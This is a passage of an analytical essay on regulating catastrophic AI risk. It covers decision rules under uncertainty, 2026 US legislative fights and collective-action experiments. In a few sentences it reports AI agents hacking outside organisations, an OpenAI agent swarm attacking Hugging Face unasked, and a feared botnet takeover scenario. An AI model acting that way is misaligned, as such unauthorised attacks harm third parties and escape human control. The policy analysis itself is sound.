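The 1% in the second row supports Casper and colleagues' argument for process rules. If companies reveal a danger only when the law requires them to report it, a repealable reporting rule is worth adopting even if almost none of the danger falls in the first period. The knowledge the rule produces nearly makes up for its burden, because it spares everyone a useless rule in the second period. In the third row, a rule prevents learning, for example by keeping people from using the technology and discovering its faults.

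Economists disagree about which row describes AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about the danger over time regardless of how much they use AI, and that some industries will be unable to stop using AI if it proves harmful. Under these assumptions, industries should adopt AI gradually and speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely.

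Their most surprising result is that a more promising technology can justify more caution. They assume that a more powerful AI does more damage if it goes wrong, so faster progress would make a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. The result holds only if the damage grows with the technology's power and exceeds its benefits.

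Gans assumes instead that people discover AI's harms only by using it, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 10 per period if it is harmful. Without learning, people should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 10%. If full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful and people can then stop using it, the threshold rises to about 18%, assuming they weigh both periods equally. Between 10% and 18%, they accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe to use in the second.

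If people can't stop using AI once they adopt it, the same numbers make immediate full adoption best only when the chance of harm is below about 5%. At 10%, the best choice is to adopt AI halfway. Gans was mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and respond to. Using AI is a poor way to find out whether it causes extinction, because nobody would survive to act on the result.

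*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. The regulator in its model knows less than the AI company, which gains more from success or suffers less from harm than the rest of society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up its technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and changes the cap as evidence arrives. The company may go slower. If it does, it has probably learned something worrying, so its caution helps everyone else too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy offers society a better worst-case result, whatever the company privately learns.

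Even with a speed limit, the regulator needs an initial view of how dangerous the technology is to work out its own preferred speed. An expert who puts the risk at 0.1% would set a very different limit from one who puts it at 50%. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should decide.

They also write that the March 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had hacked into outside organisations. Even without those incidents, the lack of a catastrophe would have been weak evidence that the risk was low, because a 5% chance of one over those three years would still have meant a 95% chance of none.

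Waiting is most valuable when a danger develops slowly and research moves quickly. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting to act on climate change can be best under those conditions, but that early action is better when learning is slow and tipping points are close. AI looks more like the second case because capabilities change within months and, in the forecasting projects described earlier, months of argument and the outcomes of short-term forecasts did little to settle the long-term dispute. If there were only a one-in-four chance of learning the truth after the first period, the 39% threshold for a permanent rule would fall to about 25%.

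### Choosing without agreed probabilities

All these calculations need a probability, but several decision rules do without one or try to stop the choice from depending on it. For example, a government might have to choose between no rule, a safety rule and a ban on advanced AI. A catastrophe would cost 1,000. The safety rule would cost 1 and reduce the damage by a tenth. The ban would prevent the catastrophe but eliminate all the benefits of AI, which might be modest or enormous.

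| Policy | If AI is catastrophic | If benefits are modest | If benefits are enormous | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −1,000 | 50 | 2,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Safety rule | −901 | 49 | 1,999 | −901 | 901 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

*Maximin* means choosing the policy with the least bad worst result, which here is the ban. Tokson recommends it when a new technology creates more than a trivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can measure that risk precisely. The main objection is that maximin ignores everything except the worst result, so it would favour the ban even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion and enormous benefits were almost certain. Tokson's condition that the risk be more than trivial avoids this absurd conclusion, but applying it requires judging how likely a catastrophe is.

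Maximin also gives little support to ordinary safety laws. The safety rule in the table makes a catastrophe less severe, but a law that only makes a catastrophe less likely leaves the worst result as bad as before and adds the cost of the law. It would therefore fail a strict maximin test. Tokson used maximin to support SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements but could not have guaranteed that no catastrophe would happen.

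*Minimax regret* compares each result with the best that any policy could have achieved in the same circumstances. If AI turns out to be enormously beneficial, a government that banned it ends up 2,000 worse off than it could have been, so its regret is 2,000. The government chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the safety rule. If the government leaves the enormous benefits out of the table, the ban's maximum regret falls to 50 and the government chooses the ban instead. The benefits a ban would give up can therefore matter as much as the catastrophe it would avoid.

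The objection to minimax regret is that the choice depends on which futures someone thought to include. If the enormous benefits were 800 instead of 2,000, the ban would win again. An optimist and a pessimist who can't agree on the probability of catastrophe are unlikely to agree on how large AI's benefits might be, so they may end up arguing about that instead.

The economist Martin Weitzman made a different case for precaution in 2009, in work on climate change. He argued that when people have little data on extreme events, they should not assume that the worst losses are vanishingly unlikely. The distribution of losses may have a "fat tail", which means that very large losses remain fairly probable. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 10, and that each loss ten times larger is only five times less likely:

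- a 10% chance of losing 10 adds 1 to the expected loss
- a 2% chance of losing 100 adds 2
- a 0.4% chance of losing 1,000 adds 4
- a 0.08% chance of losing 10,000 adds 8

The total expected loss grows without limit, and the rarest disasters contribute the most to it. If each larger loss were instead 20 times less likely than the one before, the contributions would be 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total would never exceed 2. In Weitzman's view, a cost-benefit analysis that includes only the most likely outcomes can leave out most of the expected loss.

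Critics such as the economist William Nordhaus replied that the result depends on special assumptions, including that losses have no upper limit. An unlimited loss would also justify unlimited spending on every other conceivable catastrophe, which no government can afford. AI raises a further difficulty because its benefits may have a fat tail too. If there is a small chance that AI would end most disease or make everyone many times richer, the expected loss from a ban also grows without limit. The expected losses from allowing AI and from banning it then can't be compared, because subtracting one infinite quantity from another gives no defined answer.

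*Robust decision-making*, a method RAND researchers helped develop, looks for policies that perform acceptably under many different assumptions. Analysts test a proposed policy, usually on a computer, against thousands of combinations of assumptions about the danger, the cost and how well the policy works. They look for the combinations in which it fails, revise the policy to address those failures, and test it again. The experts don't have to agree on the probabilities at the start. They may find that they support the same policy for different reasons, or learn exactly which assumption divides them.

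The rule costing 0.01 in the earlier example is robust in this sense because it is worth having under all three forecasts. The policies Narayanan and Kapoor prefer are similarly robust because they would help even if the risk were negligible. People who distrust the forecasts and people alarmed by them could therefore support many of the same low-cost measures.

But someone still has to decide which assumptions to test and what counts as acceptable performance. Looking for a policy that suits everyone also tends to lead to modest ones. The rule costing 0.01 removes only a tenth of the risk, so an expert who thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe would still expect a 45% chance after it passed. That expert has good reason both to vote for the rule and to want a much stronger one, which the expert who forecasts 0.1% would oppose.

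## The view that politics, money and rivalry explain the delay

A law that only required developers to report serious incidents would cost little, and people with very different forecasts could vote for it, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. People who blame politics think a president who opposes restrictions, an industry with money to spend, rivalry with China and an election year would have stopped most bills even if every expert had agreed that the danger was serious. The best tests of this view are Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in 2024 and the events of September 2026, when the heads of rival AI companies called for slower progress.

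### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm. They would also have had to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A new state board would have overseen them. Eminent researchers publicly disagreed about the bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill despite this dispute.

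In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave several reasons for refusing to sign the bill. He argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He objected that it set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system where mistakes would be dangerous. He also thought it might hold back innovation in California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He wanted any such law to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

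Newsom did not mention that experts were divided. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His request for evidence comes closest to an argument from expert disagreement, but a governor can say that evidence is missing even when all the experts agree that they don't know. Still, the request would have been harder to defend if Hinton, LeCun and their colleagues had jointly told him that the danger was serious.

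Newsom's signing of SB 53 a year later casts doubt on one of his reasons for the 2024 veto. SB 53 also applies only to the largest models, so if the size threshold had been decisive in 2024, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The new law was much less demanding, and Newsom had since received the expert report he commissioned at the time of the veto. Either change could explain why he signed. Experts still disagreed about extinction, so he evidently did not need them to settle that dispute first.

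### The companies' appeal in September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he said that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026).

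One was that since about the summer AI had been speeding up its own development by helping to build the next generation of models, and that this progress might outpace people's ability to understand and control the models. The other was the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

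Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise forbid such coordination.
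- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon agreed that development should slow down. Altman also promised to bring in outside evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before addressing safety.

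The three men had agreed on a direction but not on a bill. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was sceptical of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Gold and Wu reported that Anthropic shared a fear among Democrats and AI safety groups that the talks might let the industry regulate itself.

### How Washington responded

President Trump led the opposition. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) cites a post in which he asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also said that China would do nothing to hinder AI, and predicted that AI and data centres would do more for the economy than oil or the internet. In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies.

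Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. None of the main safety bills contained a moratorium. Amodei had not asked for one either, and wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

The Senate's Republican leaders were more open to a law. Majority Leader John Thune said that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). But he wanted a "light touch", and said that there are always people who talk about the worst case and that the country was in a race with China. He was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz on a bill that would require frontier companies to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight.

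Many Democrats wanted faster action. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for slower AI development to avoid a possible catastrophe. Roll Call reported that Senator Maria Cantwell wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and told her colleagues to stop saying that "the industry can do what it wants".

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Obstacle in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
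| Obernolte and Trahan | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years | Some Democrats and safety advocates opposed the override |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | Make developers guard against catastrophic risks, under federal oversight | The parties had not agreed on a text |
| Warner and Schatz | Create a safety board with enforceable standards and early access to new models | Cruz objected |
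| Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced systems | Congressional leaders had not granted a vote |
| Lieu and Moran | Require a "kill switch"; let the government order shutdowns | Too little support for a vote |

By 29 September the talks over the Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz bill had stopped. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said that the parties had not reached agreement and that he was frustrated. Republicans held 53 seats, so reaching 60 votes would have taken seven Democrats even if every Republican supported the bill, or 13 Republicans if every Democrat did.

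The known disputes in those talks were about how strict the federal standard should be and whether it should override state laws. These questions were linked because a Democrat might give up California's law for a stronger national one, but would gain nothing by giving it up for a weak one. Republicans who wanted light regulation had the opposite preference. Better forecasts of extinction might have changed how much each side was willing to concede, but would not have resolved whether California or the federal government should write the rules.

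On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a separate bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create a board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards and get access to frontier models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

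Cruz objected. He said he shared the safety concerns but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he would prefer a role for independent judges. He also wanted federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and warned against legislating hastily. One powerful senator's objection does not show how many others would have voted for the bill, and such requests are often made mainly to put the other party's refusal on record.

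Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch at the White House with technology executives, including Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The president and the executives signed a commitment that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and added that it might make sense to turn some of the steps into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies signed the voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

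The House had already planned a six-week recess lasting until after the election. According to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before then was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

### Which reasons depend on expert disagreement

Some of these reasons would lose much of their force if experts agreed that the danger was serious. Others would be unaffected.

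| Reason for not passing a bill | Who gave it | Would expert agreement remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings are false or exaggerated | Trump, Johnson | For some lawmakers |
| Restrictions would help China | Trump, Johnson, Thune, Cruz | Only if experts agreed that the risk was high |
| Companies can police themselves | Trump, Johnson | Perhaps |
| There is too little time | Barrasso | Perhaps, if the danger became a higher priority |
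| The president already has enough power | Trump | No |
| Federal law should replace differing state laws | Cruz | No |
| The federal standard is too weak to replace state laws | Cantwell | No |
| The bill gives a federal department too much power | Cruz | No |

Disbelief in the warnings depends most directly on what experts think, but Trump might have dismissed the warnings whatever experts said. He has also called climate change a hoax, even though nearly all climate scientists agree that people are causing it.

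One of Johnson's remarks sounds like Goldman's novice/2-expert problem. Kight and colleagues report that he told reporters Congress "is not the expert on this subject" because its members do not work alongside the developers. But some of those developers were asking for oversight. If Johnson had deferred to whoever knew most about the models, he would have moved towards Amodei's position. Instead, he deferred to the companies on whether they could regulate themselves but dismissed their leaders' warnings.

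The argument about China depends on how large the risk is and whether China would slow down too. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units. If the United States slows down alone, it loses an advantage worth 10 units and reduces the chance of catastrophe by only a fifth, because other countries carry on. Slowing down alone is then worthwhile only if the initial chance of catastrophe is above 50%. If both countries slow down, neither falls behind the other, each loses 1 unit from the delay, and the chance of catastrophe falls by half. Slowing down together is then worthwhile if the initial chance is above 2%.

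With these numbers, if all experts agreed on 5%, the United States would have no reason to slow down alone but a good reason to seek an agreement. A politician who rules out an agreement can therefore keep using the China argument whatever most experts think. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down such calls in early October, although his summit with President Xi had made progress. The White House had, however, taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

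Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. Some bills would also slow companies less than others. Making a company report an accident within 72 hours would barely slow it down, so fear of losing to China is a poor reason to oppose that part of Warner's bill.

The shortage of time is partly a matter of priorities, but Congress was slow on AI even when it had years and a plan that both parties had helped to write. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer. ABC News reported that little came of the plan. Congress could have funded the research without settling the odds of extinction. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking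 tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

Congress acted within weeks during the financial collapse of 2008 and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when voters were already losing their jobs or their relatives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, hurt nobody. Senator Brian Schatz, who sponsored the safety board bill with Warner, said the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a catastrophe before the election, and otherwise take up the issue afterwards.

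The pattern of support also suggests that politics mattered more than confusion. Democrats and Republicans in Congress heard the same warnings in the same week, but most of the alarm came from Democrats. If lawmakers could not tell which experts to believe, both parties would probably have hesitated about equally. Exceptions included the Republican Josh Hawley, who called for mandatory tests of frontier models before release. Expert disagreement could still have contributed to the split by letting members of each party choose the experts they preferred.

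All of this relies on what politicians told reporters during a few hectic weeks. A count of the reasons members gave in every AI hearing since 2023 would be better evidence. It could show, for instance, whether they cited expert disagreement more often when opposing a bill than when supporting one.

### Company leaders converged, but experts did not

Three company heads do not represent the field, and nothing suggests that LeCun and other sceptics changed their minds because of Amodei's essay. The episode therefore can't show what Congress would do if experts agreed.

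An appeal by rival companies was not enough to produce a law within a few weeks. This finding is limited but useful, because these companies know more about the newest models than anyone else and their leaders were asking for limits on their own businesses. If industry opposition were the only obstacle to a law, the industry's change of position should at least have made one much easier to pass.

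Distrust may explain why it did not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to go public while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Schatz asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

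Karpf and Schatz concluded that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. Trump and some other Republicans also doubted the companies' motives, but took this as a reason to ignore their warnings. Distrust of the companies can therefore strengthen the case for a law or weaken it, depending on what a politician already thinks of regulation.

The companies' disagreement over the Senate talks may also have contributed to the delay. A senator who wanted to do what the industry asked would have heard OpenAI support the negotiations and Anthropic criticise them. Both sides accept the danger but disagree about remedies, so more accurate forecasts would do little to resolve the dispute.

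### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies have spent heavily to influence Congress. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in US politics, counted 648 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 a year earlier. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024. US law does not require companies to report their lobbying spending by bill, so nobody can tell from these totals how much they spent opposing AI safety rules.

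Campaign spending is much larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups, with more than $100 million in commitments. It wants one national framework instead of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta prepared to spend $65 million on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

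This money can influence legislators who never receive any of it. If a group spends millions against one sponsor of an AI bill, other legislators may decide that sponsoring one isn't worth the trouble. Voting records would not show this effect, because the bills would never be written. The spending would deter legislators equally well if experts were unanimous.

But the industry has lost some important fights. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Many technology investors and companies supported the provision, and Cruz promoted it in the Senate. On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. They did so without agreeing on how dangerous AI was. Some wanted to protect children or musicians, and others wanted to protect the powers of their states.

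Donations are also poor evidence of influence, because donors usually choose politicians who already agree with them. To show that money delayed a law, researchers would need to find similar legislators who voted differently after facing different amounts of spending. The companies' interests differ too. Brockman helped fund a campaign against strict state laws while Altman was welcoming federal standards, and Anthropic funded the campaign's opponents.

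### Disagreement as cover

People who blame expert disagreement have a good reply. They can accept that Trump, Johnson and the companies' donors had their own reasons to oppose a law, and argue that these interests needed the dispute among experts to make their opposition respectable enough to prevail. A politician who puts the economy or the election calendar ahead of human survival sounds reckless, but can sound sensible by saying that the danger is exaggerated and naming famous scientists who agree.

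The reply is plausible for Johnson, because his other arguments, about self-regulation and China, are much easier to defend if the danger is small. If every leading researcher had told him that AI might well kill everyone, he would have had to explain why companies should be free to decide how fast to build it.

This explanation works less well for Cruz, who blocked Warner's bill while saying that he shared the concerns about safety. His stated objections were about who should hold power, and they did not depend on scientific doubt about the risks. Politicians who want to oppose a rule can usually find a justification other than expert disagreement. Congress has also failed to pass the children's online safety bill mentioned earlier, and the Senate's unanimous vote in 1997 against a treaty like the Kyoto Protocol was mostly about cost and fairness.

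Expert disagreement might still affect a close vote by giving senators cover to oppose a bill. Suppose all 47 Democrats and 11 Republicans support a bill, and two more Republicans would vote for it if they could not point to sceptical experts. The dispute leaves the bill two votes short of the 60 it needs, even though 40 of its 42 opponents would have voted no anyway. If only five Republicans supported the bill, those two senators would not change the result. None of the AI safety bills reached a vote in September, so nobody knows which example is closer to the truth.

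### After the midterms

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs lost to AI, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. These are mostly everyday harms, so the election result is not a clear mandate for laws about extinction.

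The news outlet Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests. The industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favoured safety did well, though the safety groups' success may partly reflect a good year for Democrats. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

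The bills may also become more ambitious. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. The last two go well beyond most of the bills before Congress in September. He also argued that AI has no fixed probability of disaster, because the danger depends on how people build and govern it. A legislator who accepts that argument can support precautions without deciding whose forecast is right.

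The new Congress will provide a better test of the political explanation than September did. Party control will change, but the president will stay the same, and the dispute among experts will continue unless their forecasts converge. If Congress passes a law on catastrophic risk in 2027, the dispute did not make legislation impossible, and the change of party control will be an obvious possible explanation for the law's passage. A veto by Trump would be even more direct evidence that politics explains the delay. If Democratic leaders had the votes but let the bills die because their own members could not decide which experts to trust, that would be some of the best evidence yet that disagreement delays regulation. A new attack by AI agents would complicate any of these conclusions, because it could change both the experts' forecasts and the politicians' incentives.

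## How people and negotiators act when a catastrophe is uncertain

Politicians who opposed AI bills in September 2026 talked mostly about China, federal power and the companies' motives, but people may also hold back because they don't know how dangerous AI is. Economists and psychologists have tested this by giving people money, threatening to take it away, and varying what they know about the threat. In these experiments, people usually pay to prevent a disaster even when they don't know how bad it would be, but they often pay too little when they don't know how much money is needed to prevent it.

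### Paying to avoid a loss

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game in groups of ten. The game represented climate negotiations, though the players did not know that. A group could avoid a catastrophe by buying enough poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions.

1. Each player received €11 to spend on chips and another €20 that they could lose but not spend.
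2. Each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw these figures, but nobody had to stick to them.
3. Each player then chose how many chips to buy, up to ten at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it.
4. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a further sum.

The game had four versions, each played by ten groups. In some versions, players knew only a range for the threshold, the loss or both. After they had paid, a computerised spinning wheel picked the actual value, with every value in the range equally likely.

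| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe in 18 of 20 games. In each of the two failures, one player bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. Groups that did not know the threshold bought about half as many chips. Catastrophe was certain in 16 of their 20 games and at least 80% likely in the other four.

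Players proposed higher totals when they did not know the threshold than when they did, averaging about 166 chips. But roughly four in five then bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with one in 50 when the threshold was known. In a questionnaire afterwards, players said they had used their proposals to get other people to pay.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. But even the smallest possible loss, €10, was worth preventing. By their formula, players who knew the threshold had a reason to pay their share if the loss was above €5.25. The experiment therefore can't show what people do when some experts, like Yampolskiy, expect a terrible loss and others, like LeCun, expect none.

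### Why free-riding returns

A free-rider lets other people pay for something that benefits everyone. When the threshold is 150 chips, a player loses money by free-riding if the other nine each buy their equal share of 15. Buying none would save the tenth player €6, but lose them €15 in the catastrophe and €0.75 in chip payments. Players therefore only have to trust one another to act in their own interest.

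When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the players face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. The group is safe only if everyone buys all 20 chips. Suppose they plan to, but one player secretly skips the ten expensive ones. That player saves €10 and gives up €0.50 in chip payments. The chance of catastrophe rises by ten percentage points, which costs the player €1.50 on average, so cheating leaves the player €8 better off. But if all ten players cheat this way, the group buys only 100 chips, the catastrophe is certain, and everyone ends up €10 worse off than if they had all kept to the plan.

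The players in this game all know the same range, so they have nothing to disagree about. Expert agreement might therefore be less useful than it sounds. If every AI researcher agreed that people will lose control of AI systems beyond some level of capability, but could only place that level within a wide range, each country would still be tempted to leave the costly precautions to others.

The players face that temptation because they can't make one another pay, as a legislature can with companies. The game is therefore a better model of negotiations between countries, or of voluntary promises such as those in the Paris Call, than of a vote in Congress. Its results suggest that uncertainty about the threshold is a reason to prefer binding rules to pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg drew a similar conclusion for climate change and suggested treaties that restrict trade with countries that refuse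 to join.

### How much uncertainty is too much

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how wide the range can be before free-riding pays. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back. If the range is *w* chips wide, each chip within it lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*, which is worth 15/*w* to the buyer. When everyone else is paying their share, a player therefore gains by buying the chip if

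15/*w* ≥ 0.95, or *w* ≤ 15.8

They tested this prediction on 500 students with five sets of thresholds, all centred on 150.

| Possible thresholds | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe for certain | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
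| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Widening the range by five chips on each side ended that success. If scientists reduced the uncertainty about a threshold from very high to fairly high, governments might therefore behave no differently.

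However, the dividing line depends on the size of the loss. If players stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the line would be at about 105 chips, and even the widest range in the table would leave each player with a reason to pay. By this logic, a government that believed AI was likely to cause extinction should take precautions without knowing exactly where the danger begins. A government that put the chance at 0.1% would count only a thousandth of that loss, and could again be tempted to free-ride. Disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is could therefore matter more than uncertainty about where it starts, though no laboratory can test this with losses on that scale.

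### Unknown odds

In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Nobody can give a legislator such odds for AI. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when players don't know the odds either, in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*. They gave 300 students €40 each and put them in groups of six for ten rounds. In each round a player could pay €0, €2 or €4, and everyone could see what the others had paid. If the group missed the threshold, its members lost 90% of what they had left.

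When the threshold was known to be €120, all ten groups reached it. In the other versions, it could be anything from €0, which required no precautions, to €240, which required the group to give up everything it had. The disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy is similarly wide.

Four of 20 groups paid at least €120 when players knew the odds of each threshold, compared with one of 20 when they did not. That difference could easily be due to chance, but payments were also particularly low and erratic when players did not know the odds. In one version with unknown odds, the researchers set the odds from the pattern a student made by spreading 50 balls over a blank grid without knowing why.

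How much a group paid in total depended heavily on how it began. One group facing unknown odds paid €6 in the first round and €26 in the whole game, while another paid €14 at first and €118 in total. Almost a third of all players said they had cut their payments after seeing others pay little. Uncertainty about the deadline may have a different effect. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020), players who did not know when they had to reach the target were more generous early on but divided the burden less equally.

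A much larger experiment found that unknown odds had no effect. *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments* (Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,500 people chosen to represent the Spanish population. Each belonged to a group of five and had €5 in a shared safe that a thief might empty. The group could make theft much less likely by paying enough for better security, which would cost €5 or €10 in total. Some participants knew that the two prices were equally likely, while others knew only what the two possible prices were. Some also knew the exact odds that the security would work, while others knew only the minimum odds.

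People paid about €2.70 on average in all four versions, more than the €2 each needed to cover the higher price, so most groups were as safe as they could be. With so many participants, the researchers would probably have noticed any sizeable effect.

This result does not contradict Barrett and Dannenberg, because the Spanish participants never knew the threshold for certain. It shows that hiding the odds does little further harm in a game where people are already unsure of the threshold and of what others will do. Cabrales and colleagues thought that this existing uncertainty might explain the result, and that altruism might have hidden an effect. Protection also cost at most 40% of the group's money, whereas the top threshold in Dannenberg's game would have taken all of it. Cabrales and colleagues concluded that policymakers need not worry much about unknown odds, but a game played for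 €5 is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

### Early warnings

If uncertainty about the threshold discourages people from paying, a warning that narrows the range might encourage them. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this on 240 people in Australia in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025). They used a game much like Dannenberg's, in which the threshold was either $120 or anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower.

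| What players knew about the threshold | Average payment per group | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Only the precise warning clearly increased payments. The rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance, because each version had just ten groups. Groups given the precise warning could have made themselves completely safe by paying $22 per person, but only two of the ten did.

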